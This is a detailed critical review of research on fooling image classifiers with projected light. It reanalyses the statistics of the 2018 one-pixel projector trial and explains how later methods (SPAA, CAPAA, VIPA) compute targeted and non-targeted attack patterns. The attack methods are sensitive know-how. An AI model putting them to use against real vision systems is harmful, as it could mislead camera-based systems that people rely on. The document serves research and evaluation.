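A classifier normally gives the same score each time it receives the same file, but its score for a physical scene varies between photographs because sensor noise, flicker in the lighting and the camera's automatic settings change the image slightly. In the ten-figurine trial, the score for "frog" ranged from 0.842 to 0.933 across 20 photographs of the toy frog without projected light, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Across 20 photographs of the toy deer under plain white light, the score for "deer" ranged from 0.242 to 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.145.

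Suppose one pattern leaves the true class's score 0.05 higher on average than another, which makes it worse for the attacker. If the program compares one photograph of each and the errors follow a bell curve, it picks the worse pattern about 8% of the time with the frog's noise and about 40% of the time with the deer's, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The selection rule makes this worse because a parent's score is usually measured once and then stored, so a pattern that benefits from one lucky photograph can stay in the population and beat better trials for many generations. Das and Konar (2005), in *An Improved Differential Evolution Scheme for Noisy Optimization Problems*, argue that differential evolution is too greedy for noisy measurements. They propose replacing a parent only if the trial beats it by a margin that grows with the noise. In their simulations, this margin combined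 with a randomly varying $F$ outperformed the original method on four of five test functions. They did not test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much the margin helped.

A simpler remedy is to photograph each pattern several times and average the scores. Averaging $n$ measurements divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ (Jin and Branke, 2005, *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*), so four photographs halve the noise but take four times as long. Reducing the deer's noise to the frog's level would take about 34 photographs per pattern.

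Jin and Branke also discuss using a larger population, in which similar candidates partly make up for each other's errors. The studies they reviewed gave conflicting results on whether this works better than repeating measurements when the total number of measurements is fixed. A few even found that moderate noise helps a search escape poor solutions. Nichols and Jasper do not mention averaging or a margin in their search.

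Noise can also exaggerate the final result. Among 200 photographs of an unchanging scene, the lowest score will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, which is 0.07 below it with the frog's noise and 0.40 below it with the deer's. An attacker who reports the lowest score from the search therefore overstates the pattern's effect, and should photograph the winning pattern again. Nichols and Jasper do not say whether the final scores for the horse and the car come from the search or from new photographs.

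### The printed horse and the toy car

For this first phase, Nichols and Jasper used a Casio XJ-A257 projector and a Logitech C930e webcam in an office where they had little control over the lighting. The 32-by-32 frame was black apart from the one coloured pixel, and the ResNet38 classified each photograph.

Nichols and Jasper first attacked a picture of a horse, which they chose at random from CIFAR-10, printed and fixed to the wall in front of the projector and camera. Under the projected square, the classifier's score for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. They don't say whether the picture was a training or test image. If they drew from the whole dataset, there was a five in six chance that the classifier had been trained on it, which could help explain the high initial score.

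The label probably changed too. For it to stay "horse", no other class could be above 22%, so at least four classes would have to share the remaining 78%. Usually, most of the remainder goes to one or two classes. But without the predicted label, the horse can't be confirmed as a non-targeted success.

Next, they placed a yellow toy car in front of the camera and repeated the procedure.

| | Automobile | Truck |
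|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 89% | 11% |
| Under the projected square | 43% | 57% |

The classifier now called the car a truck, so the attack succeeded as a non-targeted one. It doesn't count as a targeted success because Nichols and Jasper do not say they had chosen "truck" beforehand. Truck was already the only serious alternative before the attack. Su and colleagues likewise found that some wrong labels are much easier to reach than others. For example, their one-pixel attack could get a cat classified as a dog far more easily than as an automobile.

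The two drops are easier to compare as odds, the score of the true class divided by the combined score of all other classes. The horse's odds dropped from 49 to about 0.28, a factor of roughly 170. The car's odds dropped from about 8 to 0.75, a factor of 11. The light therefore affected the horse much more, although a label change is reported only for the car. A smaller effect was enough to change the car's label because the classifier was less certain about it from the start.

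Each demonstration used a single object, so they can't show how often such an attack works. Nichols and Jasper give one score before and one after each attack, but don't report how much the scores varied across repeated photographs. The original car was no longer available for the second phase, so they used a red one.

The camera, projector and object also kept the same position and orientation throughout, so Nichols and Jasper say they would not call the car result a "3D attack". They did not test whether the square would still work if someone turned the car or moved the camera. The classifier was so sensitive to distance and orientation that a small movement could have weakened the attack or caused an error by itself.

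The projected square was also plainly visible. The search selected only for a lower score, not for a fainter square.

Nichols and Jasper give no figures for the effect of squares that fell on the background instead of the object. Even these squares could change the predictions, which makes the results harder to explain. The classifier may have learned to use the background as a clue, the square may have looked like part of another object, or the camera may have changed its exposure for the whole picture.

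The most important gap is that Nichols and Jasper report no scores for this phase under the black frame alone, uniform light or a randomly placed square. They compare only the original scene with the attacked scene, so it is unclear whether the falls from 98% to 22% and from 89% to 43% depended on the position and colour found by the search, or whether almost any extra light would have had a similar effect. They added white light and random squares as controls in their trial with ten figurines.

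## The ten-object trial: pattern or plain light?

In their second phase, Nichols and Jasper placed one figurine for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in front of the camera. They compared the pattern found by search with a random pattern and with plain white light, and for most figurines the search added very little to the effect of extra light alone.

### The second set-up

To steady the scores, Nichols and Jasper used the white base, the neutral density filter and a foam block to reduce stray reflections from the projector. The filter was an ND8, which by the usual naming lets through an eighth of the light. They say the scores became much more stable, but report this as an observation, not a measurement. They also switched to an Epson VS250 projector and a Logitech C615 webcam.

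Before recording an object, they moved it around until the classifier gave the true class its highest score. They kept no record of this step. Then they photographed the object under four conditions in sequence, changing only the light:

1. ambient light only (the baseline)
2. a plain white frame from the projector
3. a white frame with one pixel at a random position in the 32 by 32 grid
4. a white frame with one pixel whose position and colour came from the search.

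They photographed each object 20 times under each of the first three conditions and 200 times during the search, which tested 50 candidates in each of four rounds. This makes 260 photographs per object and 2,600 in total.

The repositioning favours the baseline, because an object in the best position for ambient light will probably score lower under any other light, just as it would if it were moved slightly. It would have been fairer to find the best position under white light too, or to use several positions for both.

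On the white base, a frame with a square differed from plain white light in only one of its 1,024 cells. The last three conditions were therefore very similar, and the trial cannot show whether a bright spot on a black base, as in the first phase, needs to be in a particular place.

### Scores for the ten figurines

The table gives the mean score of the true class under each condition.

| Figurine | Ambient light | Plain white | Random square | Searched square |
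|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Automobile | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bird | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Horse | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ship | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
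| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

The automobile, bird, horse and ship kept almost their full score throughout, and the other six fell. Nichols and Jasper summarise this as light disrupting six of the ten classes, but they tested only one figurine per class, so that share is very uncertain. If the ten were a random sample, six out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%.

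A score of 1.000 can also hide a large change. If the true class has only one serious rival and leads it by 12 in the raw numbers, the score is 0.999994. If the light cuts that lead to 8, the score is 0.9997, which still rounds to 1.000. The same drop of 4, starting from a lead of 4, would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.50. The bird and the horse each dropped to 0.993 in at least one photograph under plain white light, so the light had some effect on them. The raw numbers would show how much, but Nichols and Jasper report only scores.

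The paper does not report the predicted labels for the figurines either, but some can be inferred from the scores. The truck is a clear case of reduced confidence without an error. Its lowest score in any photograph was 0.729 under plain white light, 0.634 with a random square and 0.507 during the search. All three are above 0.5, so the classifier labelled the truck correctly in all 240 photographs with projected light, even though the truck counts as one of the six disrupted classes.

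The results for the deer and the dog are unclear because their mean scores under projected light lie between 0.386 and 0.545, a range where the label depends on the highest score among the other classes. Under plain white light, the deer's median score was 0.516, so the label was still "deer" in at least half of the photographs.

The airplane, cat and frog fell far below one half. The cat never scored above 0.020 under plain white light or above 0.047 with random squares, and the frog never scored above 0.015 under white light. With ten classes, a score below 0.1 guarantees an error, so the classifier mislabelled all 60 of these photographs. The airplane's median score under white light was 0.101, at which the label could be correct only if the other nine classes shared the rest almost equally.

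Many of the clearest errors in the 2018 data therefore needed no pattern. During the search, the frog's score rose to 0.576 in at least one photograph, so the classifier recognised it again there.

### What the square added to the white light

The effect of the square is the fall with the square minus the fall under plain white light. Nichols and Jasper report both falls but do not subtract them. In the table, a positive difference means the square helped the attacker.

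| Figurine | Fall under plain white | Extra fall, random square | Extra fall, searched square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.849 | +0.037 | +0.018 |
| Cat | 0.981 | −0.002 | −0.014 |
| Deer | 0.483 | −0.029 | +0.043 |
| Dog | 0.481 | +0.030 | +0.125 |
| Frog | 0.881 | −0.023 | −0.064 |
| Truck | 0.168 | +0.014 | +0.006 |
| Average | 0.64 | less than +0.01 | +0.02 |

For these six figurines, plain white light accounts for about 97% of the average fall under the searched squares. Nichols and Jasper similarly write that white light alone was in many cases as effective as the other attacks, and they consider the decline noteworthy however simple its cause.

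The dog is the only figurine for which the search clearly did better than white light. The difference of 0.125 is about six times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages. The difference is only 1.3 standard errors for the deer and less than half a standard error for the airplane and the truck. Even for the dog, most of the effect came from white light, which cut the odds of "dog" from about 142 to 1.05. The searched squares lowered them further to 0.63.

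The negative results for the cat and the frog are too large to be chance, but they are little help in judging the search. White light had already reduced both scores to below 0.01, so no pattern could lower them much further. Only the deer, dog and truck had scores that could still fall substantially, and their average difference is +0.06.

For the frog, the position or colour of the square did matter. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.003 under plain white light and 0.076 with random squares, and the highest score with the squares was 0.360. Nichols and Jasper do not say whether the random square moved between photographs, but this spread suggests that it did. Since a square in a white frame removes light, some squares may have shaded the frog or the background enough to recover part of the score lost under white light.

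### A stray airplane photograph

Under plain white light, one photograph of the airplane scored 0.997, almost the same as under ambient light. The other 19 averaged about 0.106. No other photograph can have scored that high, because the standard deviation would then have been much larger than the reported 0.198. The high score accounts for about 96% of the variance.

Without it, the airplane's mean under plain white light is lower than its mean during the search (0.133). The difference changes from +0.018 to −0.027, so plain light then did slightly better than the searched squares.

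Under white light, the highest scores of the deer (0.997) and the truck (1.000) were also close to their baselines. The program may have saved a photograph before the white frame appeared or before the camera had adjusted to it. Nichols and Jasper do not mention a pause between projecting and photographing. In *VIPA*, a paper on attacks that work from several viewpoints, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) waited 200 milliseconds each time.

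Leaving out the highest white-light photograph for all three figurines lowers the search's average advantage from 0.02 to less than 0.01. The medians, which a single outlier hardly affects, also show little advantage for the search. The median score was lower under plain white light than during the search for the airplane, cat, frog and truck, and higher only for the deer and the dog.

A delay of this kind would have done more harm during the search. Under plain white light, the frame changes only once, so only the first photograph or two can be wrong, but in the search every photograph follows a change of pattern. If the camera had always recorded the previous pattern, the program would have assigned each score to the wrong candidate, and the search would have been no better than guessing. This could explain why the searched squares did little better than the random ones. However, the dog's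 searched squares scored 0.096 lower on average than its random squares, more than three times the standard error, which is evidence against this explanation.

### Averages and lowest scores in the search

The mean for the search covers all 200 candidates, but an attacker would use only the best pattern, so the mean understates what the search achieved. For example, the first 50 candidates for the dog were probably random squares. If they averaged 0.482, like the squares in the random condition, the other 150 must have averaged about 0.354. Nichols and Jasper do not give the scores for each round, which would have shown directly whether the search was improving.

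Comparing lowest scores favors the search, because its lowest score comes from ten times as many photographs as were taken under plain white light. The table compares the lowest scores for the three figurines whose scores had room to fall. The third column gives the estimated lowest score in 200 photographs under plain light, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Figurine | Plain white, lowest of 20 | Plain white, expected lowest of 200 | Random squares, lowest of 20 | Search, lowest of 200 |
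|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.242 | 0.12 | 0.327 | 0.144 |
| Dog | 0.390 | 0.27 | 0.136 | 0.123 |
| Truck | 0.729 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.507 |

The deer's lowest score in the search is about what chance would produce under plain light. But this depends on the stray photograph at 0.997, which inflates the spread. Without that photograph, the expected lowest score is about 0.23, and the search looks better.

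The best square found by differential evolution lowered the dog's score well below anything expected from white light. The best of only 20 random squares lowered it almost as much, so an attacker could find an effective square without differential evolution.

The truck's lowest score is the most interesting for an attacker because it is 0.18 below the expected value and 0.13 below the best random square. It may come from an effective pattern or from one unusual photograph. Projecting the same pattern again would have shown which, but Nichols and Jasper do not report doing so.

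### Why some figurines fell and others did not

Nichols and Jasper call the large differences between classes a key topic for further work and offer two possible explanations. One is the size of the object in the picture. Most of the figurines whose scores fell were relatively small, but the truck's score also fell, even though it was the largest.

The truck is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its score fell the least of the six (0.17, compared with at least 0.48 for the others) and its label never changed. A small object also leaves more of the frame to the background, which the white light also changes, so a link between size and sensitivity is plausible. But size can't be the only cause, because the largest figurine's score fell while the scores of four smaller ones hardly changed. Nichols and Jasper do not report how much of the picture each figurine filled.

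Their other explanation is that the horses in the training images may all look alike and closely match the figurine, while breeds of dog differ much more. This fits the results for the horse and the dog but not the bird, because birds vary in shape and colour at least as much as dogs do, yet the bird figurine kept its full score. Nichols and Jasper did not measure similarity, for example by comparing the figurines with the training images.

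The material may also matter, since white light changes the camera's image of a pale or shiny surface differently from its image of a dark one. With only one figurine per class, the trial can't separate any of these explanations from the peculiarities of the individual toy. Nichols and Jasper say it is unclear whether the differences come from the classes or from the figurines they chose.

The result can depend heavily on the object and the set-up. In the first phase, the horse and the car both lost much of their score, but in the second phase, the horse and car figurines lost almost nothing. The second phase replaced the yellow car with a red one, which the classifier was more certain about from the start, and replaced the printed picture of a horse with a figurine. The projector, camera, base and brightness also changed, so it is impossible to say which change made the difference.

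### The check with a second network

Nichols and Jasper also observed a shift in the top label of ResNet50, a larger ImageNet network, which suggests that the effect was not limited to one small CIFAR-10 network.

The ResNet50 test does not help separate pattern from brightness, because the paper does not report under which conditions the label shifted or how often. If the label shifted as much under plain white light as with a searched square, the test would only confirm that the white light mattered. The squares were also found by searching against the other classifier, so their effect on ResNet50 would have measured how well a pattern transfers between models.

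A shifted label is not always a serious mistake either, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related. A change from one dog breed to another would count as a shift. For some of the figurines, Nichols and Jasper could have worked around the mismatch between the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classes by, for example, adding up the scores of all the dog breeds and reporting how the total changed under each condition.

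### Plain light as the reference in later work

The later paper *SPAA* avoids part of the problem by comparing a photograph of each attack with one of the same scene under uniform grey projector light. Any change of label between the two photographs therefore comes from the pattern rather than from switching on the projector.

*SPAA* also repeats the 2018 search, using 13 scenes and three ImageNet classifiers. The original single pixel was too weak, so *SPAA* enlarged it to a square of 41 by 41 pixels in a 256 by 256 projector image, covering 2.6% of the frame compared with 0.1% in 2018. The squares reduced the score of the true class but changed the label in only 6 of 39 non-targeted attempts. *SPAA*'s own full-frame patterns succeeded in 37 of 39 attempts at their weakest setting, so a pattern can fool a classifier without help from the base illumination.

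Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, also used a grey reference and tested their patterns on ten objects. They photographed each object from seven camera poses: the original one, four turned by 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and two with a different focal length. Their patterns changed the label in 82% of cases, averaged over three classifiers and four limits on how visible the pattern could be. Nichols and Jasper had noticed that a new angle can cause an error by itself, so such a figure should be compared with the error rate under plain grey light from the same poses.

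*VIPA* goes further in using plain light as the standard. It defines the "true" label for each classifier as the one that classifier gives most often to grey-lit photographs of the scene from different viewpoints. A clock can therefore count as either "wall clock" or "analog clock", depending on which label the classifier gives more often. This rule also removes the effect of brightness by definition. Under it, the true label of the 2018 cat would have been whatever wrong label the classifier usually gave it under plain white light, and a pattern would have succeeded only by changing that label.

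Han and colleagues projected the competing patterns one after another at each of 20 new viewpoints before moving the camera, so every pattern was tested on the same views of the same object. *SPAA*, *CAPAA* and *VIPA* share an author, Bingyao Huang, so their agreement on this approach is not independent evidence for it.

### A trial that would separate pattern from brightness

A repeat of the 2018 trial could combine these methods with a few further controls:

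1. Use several different objects per class, each in several positions, including positions where it does not get its highest score.
2. Fix the camera's exposure and colour balance, and wait after every change of light.
3. Dim the base until plain light leaves the scores well away from both 0 and 1, so that a pattern can still make a visible difference.
4. Run the search, keep the best pattern for each object and discard the score that it received during the search.
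5. Photograph the object again many times under ambient light, the plain base, the best pattern and the same square at random positions, with all four conditions in random order.
6. Record the predicted label and the raw numbers as well as the scores.

The random order protects the comparison from slow changes, such as a warming lamp or fading daylight. Nichols and Jasper ran each condition in one block, so any such change would have looked like an effect of the light pattern.

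The patterns and their controls should also supply equal amounts of light. On a white base they nearly do, because a single square removes at most about 0.1% of the light. On a black base, the square supplies nearly all the light, so plain white would be much too bright a control. The best control there is a square of the same size and colour in a different place.

Twenty photographs per condition are too few for a noisy object. With the deer's standard deviation of 0.145 under white light, an experimenter would need about 130 photographs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With 20, the difference would have to be about 0.13 for the same 80% chance, which is three times the difference Nichols and Jasper found for the deer.

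However, more photographs of the same toy cannot replace more toys. With five objects per class, the trial would give 50 comparisons between the best pattern and its control. If the patterns had no effect, the best pattern would score lower than its control in about 25 comparisons, and in 32 or more only about 3% of the time.

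## Non-targeted and targeted attacks

Nichols and Jasper write that light-based attacks can be targeted or non-targeted. They searched only for light that would lower the score of the true class. This could cause a non-targeted misclassification, as it did with the toy car, but they never aimed for a particular wrong label. Later researchers chose labels in advance and often got the classifier to output them, using methods that need far more information about the classifier and the scene.

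### The two objectives

Bingyao Huang and Haibin Ling define both attacks formally in *SPAA*, and later papers on projector attacks use nearly the same definitions. Suppose the projector shows an image $x$ and the camera takes the photograph $I_x$. The classifier gives class $i$ the score $f_i(I_x)$, the true class is $y$, and the attacker's chosen class is $t$. A non-targeted attack succeeds if

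$$\arg\max_i f_i(I_x) \neq y$$

and a targeted attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_i f_i(I_x) = t, \qquad t \neq y$$

where "arg max" means the class with the highest score. Both attacks also have to keep the photograph close to the one under plain grey light:

$$D(I_x, I_{x_0}) < \epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the plain grey projector image, $D$ measures the difference between two photographs, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the attacker accepts. Nichols and Jasper set no such limit.

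The success conditions are either true or false, so a search program can't use them to rank two patterns that both fail. It uses the scores instead, looking for the pattern with the lowest $f_y(I_x)$ in a non-targeted attack and the highest $f_t(I_x)$ in a targeted attack.

An attack can reach its score threshold without changing the predicted label. In their digital one-pixel attack, Su and colleagues stopped a targeted search once the target class scored above 0.5, because no other class could then score higher. On ImageNet, they stopped the non-targeted search once the true class scored below 0.05. With 1,000 classes, a score just under 0.05 can still be the highest, so they had to check separately whether another class scored higher.

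### Why a chosen label is harder to reach

Softmax turns a classifier's raw outputs $z$ into scores. A non-targeted attack needs $z_j > z_y$ for at least one class $j$ other than $y$, while a targeted attack needs $z_t > z_j$ for every class $j$ other than the target $t$. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, any of nine classes can satisfy the first condition, but the second requires $z_t$ to exceed all nine other values, or all 999 on an ImageNet classifier.

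The example below uses invented numbers for a toy car. A patch of light hides a car-like feature and lowers the raw score for "automobile" by 3, without affecting the other scores. The six classes not shown have scores too low to matter.

| Class | Raw number before | Score before | Raw number under the light | Score under the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 6 | 0.875 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Truck | 4 | 0.118 | 4 | 0.70 |
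| Ship | 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Frog | −2 | 0.0003 | −2 | 0.002 |

This is enough for a non-targeted attack to succeed, because "truck" becomes the top class. A targeted attack aiming for "frog" is still far from success, since the raw number for "frog" would have to rise by more than 6 to pass the one for "truck". The score for "frog" has still risen about sixfold, because the score for "automobile" fell. A targeted search that follows the scores may therefore start by favouring patterns that lower the score for "automobile", and these patterns lead to "truck".

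A non-targeted attack can succeed just by degrading the image. Hu, Shi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Color Projection*, laid a flat patch of a single colour over 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tried 27 colours. The most effective colour, magenta, changed the label of 98.1% of the pictures, and the least effective, mid-grey, changed 77.8%. A grey patch contains no features of any other object, so these errors probably came from hidden detail and lost contrast. Many of the mistakes were also mild, and most of the pictures of a cliff, for example, were labelled "alp" under various colours.

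The one-pixel experiments by Su and colleagues give a rough measure of how much harder targeted attacks are than non-targeted ones. On the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, changing one pixel could move a picture into about two of the nine wrong classes on average. An attack on a randomly chosen target class therefore worked about one time in five, while a non-targeted attack worked on roughly two thirds of the pictures.

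Su and colleagues also compared two ways to carry out a non-targeted attack on the original test set. Trying all nine target classes in turn changed the label of 23% to 32% of pictures, depending on the network. Lowering the true class's score directly worked about as well or slightly better, and it needed one search per picture instead of nine. An attacker who will accept any wrong label therefore has little reason to pick targets.

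### What the 2018 search aimed for

Nichols and Jasper do not name an intended wrong class for any object, and they count a larger fall in the true class's score as a more powerful attack. They use "targeted" again when they suggest "more targeted optimization approaches" for future work, by which they mean searching the sensitive parts of the image first. They cite an earlier physical attack with a chosen label, a printed patch that causes a specific misclassification, but they did not try to do the same with light.

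The toy car comes closest to a targeted success. Its reported scores for "automobile" and "truck" add up to 100% both before the attack and under the projected square. If the other eight classes stayed near zero throughout the search, every point that "automobile" lost went to "truck", and a search to raise the "truck" score would have ranked the squares in the same order as a search to lower the "automobile" score.

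An attacker who had picked "truck" beforehand would therefore probably have succeeded, but "truck" was the easiest choice because it was already in second place. The 2018 data do not show whether light can bring up a label that starts near zero, such as "frog", which would be more useful to know. Nichols and Jasper report no targeted attacks, although Huang and Ling's statement that the 2018 method needs hundreds of photographs "for each targeted attack" could give the opposite impression.

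The missing test would have required 90 searches, one for each of nine possible targets for ten figurines, or 18,000 photographs at 200 per search. Huang and Ling's equipment completed such a search in about a minute, so the test would have taken only about an hour and a half per classifier.

### The one-pixel search on ImageNet classifiers

Huang and Ling included targeted attacks when they repeated the 2018 search with a 41 by 41 square, but they used ImageNet classifiers. For each of the 13 scenes and three classifiers, they made ten targeted attempts and one non-targeted attempt.

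| Classifier | Targeted successes | Target among the five highest scores | Non-targeted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0 of 130 | 2 of 130 | 2 of 13 |
| ResNet-18 | 0 of 130 | 0 of 130 | 1 of 13 |
| VGG-16 | 0 of 130 | 2 of 130 | 3 of 13 |

They attribute the failure of the targeted attacks to the shape of the pattern. A coloured square can lower confidence in the true label, but it is too simple to raise the score of a particular class, and a photograph with a bright square in it looks nothing like a typical picture of the target. They add that digital targeted attacks are already much harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the images are larger and there are 100 times as many classes.

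Two other results support the first part of this explanation. The squares changed the photographs more than the weakest full-frame patterns in *SPAA*, with an average difference of 8.0 to 8.4 compared with 6.3 to 6.6 on the same scale. Those weaker patterns still reached their target in 61% of attempts, so a lack of light was not why the squares failed. Su and colleagues raised the targeted success rate on one CIFAR-10 network from 19.82% to 40.57% by changing three pixels instead of one. The non-targeted rate rose proportionally much less, from 68.71% to 86.53%. More freedom to vary the pattern seems to matter most when the attacker wants a particular label.

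However, the result does not establish what a projected square can do to a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the number of classes alone makes a large difference. Suppose the squares cause an error in 6 of 39 attempts, as they did here, and the wrong label is random. With 999 possible wrong labels, the expected number of targeted successes in all 390 attempts is 0.06. With the nine wrong labels in CIFAR-10, it is about seven.

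Su and colleagues digitally changed one pixel in original CIFAR-10 test pictures and reached a chosen label in a few per cent of attempts. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel could make the classifier assign any of the other nine classes. A projected square gives less control over colour than an edited pixel, but it can cover several pixels of the classifier's input.

The search was also short. Huang and Ling used the same search settings as Nichols and Jasper, presumably about 200 photographs per attack, whereas the digital attack on ImageNet averaged 25,600 evaluations. A longer search might have found a few targeted successes, although the square's simple shape would still have limited it.

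### How SPAA reaches a chosen label

A full-frame pattern gives the attacker much more freedom, but it has too many values to find by trial and error. A projector image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, while a single coloured pixel is described by five numbers. The attacker needs the gradient of the target's score, and measuring it directly would take one photograph per value. Huang and Ling collected about 500 training photographs in three minutes. At that rate, a single gradient step would take almost 20 hours.

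They avoided this by training a neural network, PCNet, to predict the photograph from the projector image. For each scene they projected 500 different images and photographed the results. PCNet learned from these pairs in about six and a half minutes on three graphics cards. It has two parts:

- WarpingNet learns the geometry, meaning which projector pixel lands on which part of the photograph.
- ShadingNet learns how the surface and the camera change the colours.

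PCNet also receives a photograph of the scene under plain grey light and a mask of the areas that the projector lights directly. The mask stops PCNet from predicting a pattern where the projector cannot reach. On 200 colourful test images, using the mask and a rough shading preview built from the mask reduced the average prediction error from 12.0 to 10.5.

Once PCNet can stand in for the projector and camera, the gradient follows from the chain rule:

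$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \hat{I}_x}\,\frac{\partial \hat{I}_x}{\partial x}$$

where $\hat{I}_x$ is the predicted photograph. The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from PCNet. The computer can now calculate all 196,608 values together without taking a photograph.

For a targeted attack, the program starts with a plain grey projector image and repeats these steps 50 times:

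1. Predict the photograph and measure how much it differs from the one under grey light.
2. If the target's score is below 0.9, or if the difference is still below a set minimum, change the projector image to raise the target's score.
3. Otherwise, change the projector image to make the predicted photograph look more like the grey one.
4. Cut off any values that the projector can't show.

At the end, the program keeps the successful image with the smallest difference. Step 2 of the printed pseudocode has the wrong sign, which would push the image away from the target. This must be a misprint, because the accompanying formula has the right sign.

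The thresholds in step 2 give the attack a safety margin. Digital attacks often stop as soon as the target class has the highest score. When Huang and Ling projected patterns calculated this way, the patterns failed to fool the classifiers, because the real photograph always differs a little from the prediction. A target score of 0.9 can drop somewhat and still be the highest. The minimum difference has a similar purpose, and raising it makes the attack stronger but easier to see. Huang and Ling also tried combining the two aims in a single weighted sum, but this worked less well than alternating between them.

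They tested minimum differences from 5 to 11. The table gives the results for these two settings.

| Classifier | Targeted, minimum 5 | Non-targeted, minimum 5 | Targeted, minimum 11 | Non-targeted, minimum 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 54 of 130 (42%) | 11 of 13 | 100 of 130 (77%) | 13 of 13 |
| ResNet-18 | 95 of 130 (73%) | 13 of 13 | 127 of 130 (98%) | 13 of 13 |
| VGG-16 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 13 of 13 | 123 of 130 (95%) | 13 of 13 |

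These results, together with OPAD's 31 successes in 64 attempts, are good evidence that projected light can make a classifier output a label chosen in advance. The general claim in the 2018 list is therefore correct, although the evidence for it comes from other methods and other classifiers.

The non-targeted success rates are so high that they hardly distinguish the methods. Huang and Ling also tested a two-step attack, which first alters the photograph digitally and then calculates a projector image to match. It succeeded in 37 of 39 non-targeted attempts, the same number as the new method at its weakest setting. In the targeted test, it succeeded in only 123 of 390 attempts, compared with 239 for the new method, even though the two-step attack's patterns changed the photographs more.

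At the weakest setting, the target class had the highest score in 54 of 130 attempts on Inception v3 and was among the five highest in 88. Stronger patterns increased the number of successes up to a point, but raising the minimum from 9 to 11 added only one on this classifier.

The conditions in all these tests favoured the attacker. The camera, object and room light had not changed since PCNet was trained on the scene, and the attacker had the weights of the classifier under attack. PCNet needs another 500 training photographs for each new scene.

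### Several classifiers and the hen problem

A pattern made for one classifier often fails on another, so Li and colleagues designed CAPAA to make a single pattern that attacks several classifiers. For a non-targeted attack, CAPAA lowers a weighted sum of the raw scores that the classifiers give the true class.

The same simple sum was less reliable for targeted attacks. When Li and colleagues tried to turn a teddy bear into a "rooster", a classifier might return "hen" instead, which would count as a success only for a non-targeted attack. The pattern had added something bird-like, but "rooster" scored only slightly higher than other classes in the simulation, so small errors in the real projection were enough for a similar class to overtake it.

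To fix this, they divide all the raw numbers by a "temperature" $T$ before softmax. Suppose "rooster" leads "hen" by 3 and no other class matters. At the normal temperature of 1, the score for "rooster" is 0.95, so the program can raise it only slightly. At a temperature of 3, the lead counts as only 1 and the score is 0.73. To get back to 0.95, the lead has to grow to about 9. The program therefore keeps increasing the target's lead over the most similar classes, which leaves more room for errors in the projection. Li and colleagues vary the temperature during the search. Their comparisons leave out other parts of the method but not this one, so they do not report how many hens were classified as roosters because of it.

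CAPAA also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the picture that most affect the classifiers' output, because light on the background may disappear behind the object or leave the frame when the camera moves.

In the non-targeted test across seven camera poses, CAPAA succeeded 82% of the time and *SPAA* 65%. CAPAA's success rate was the same with the concentration on important areas switched off, so this feature made the patterns less visible but not more effective. Without the joint attack on all the classifiers, the rate fell to 61.75%, even though fooling one classifier is easier than fooling three. A pattern that works on three networks probably relies less on the quirks of any one of them, and so is less affected by small projection errors.

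The advantage almost disappears on classifiers that the program did not attack during the search. On four such networks, CAPAA changed the label in 29% to 58% of cases, only two to four percentage points more often than *SPAA*. CAPAA is therefore "classifier-agnostic" mainly across the classifiers used in the search, and results can vary widely even among those. In a test on the teddy bear with four classifiers used in the search, its average success rate was 85% on VGG-16 but 15% on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

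Li and colleagues plot success rates for targeted attacks as curves but don't tabulate them. They describe these attacks as much more challenging, with lower average success. A later comparison in *VIPA* gives targeted success rates for CAPAA, though under different conditions.

### Many viewpoints

PCNet learns the scene from a single camera position, so both *SPAA* and CAPAA calculate their patterns for one view. Han and colleagues replace PCNet with a three-dimensional model. They photograph the scene from 18 positions under several projector images, then use Gaussian splatting to represent its surfaces as many small, soft-edged discs. Each disc has a position, orientation, size, opacity, colour and roughness. From these properties, the computer can calculate what a camera would record from a new position under a new projector image.

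The attack follows the same alternating steps as before, but it averages the results over all 18 viewpoints and sums them over three classifiers. The program strengthens the attack until even the worst combination of viewpoint and classifier reaches the required confidence. Building the model takes 15 minutes, and thirty rounds then take about 30 to 45 minutes on a laptop.

Han and colleagues tested the patterns from 20 new viewpoints per object. For an envelope, these ranged from 57 degrees on the left to 47 degrees on the right. With three classifiers and three settings for pattern strength, this made 180 trials for each object and type of attack. Each cell gives the non-targeted rate first and the targeted rate second.

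| Object and target | *SPAA* | *CAPAA* | *VIPA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrobe, target "barrel" | 53% / 4% | 49% / 11% | 71% / 18% |
| Envelope, target "file" | 63% / 8% | 65% / 17% | 76% / 28% |
| Hair spray, target "cocktail shaker" | 47% / 13% | 59% / 24% | 63% / 40% |
| Jersey, target "sweatshirt" | 70% / 5% | 54% / 36% | 91% / 56% |
| Water jug, target "coffeepot" | 59% / 6% | 57% / 6% | 73% / 18% |
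| Average | 58% / 7% | 57% / 19% | 75% / 32% |

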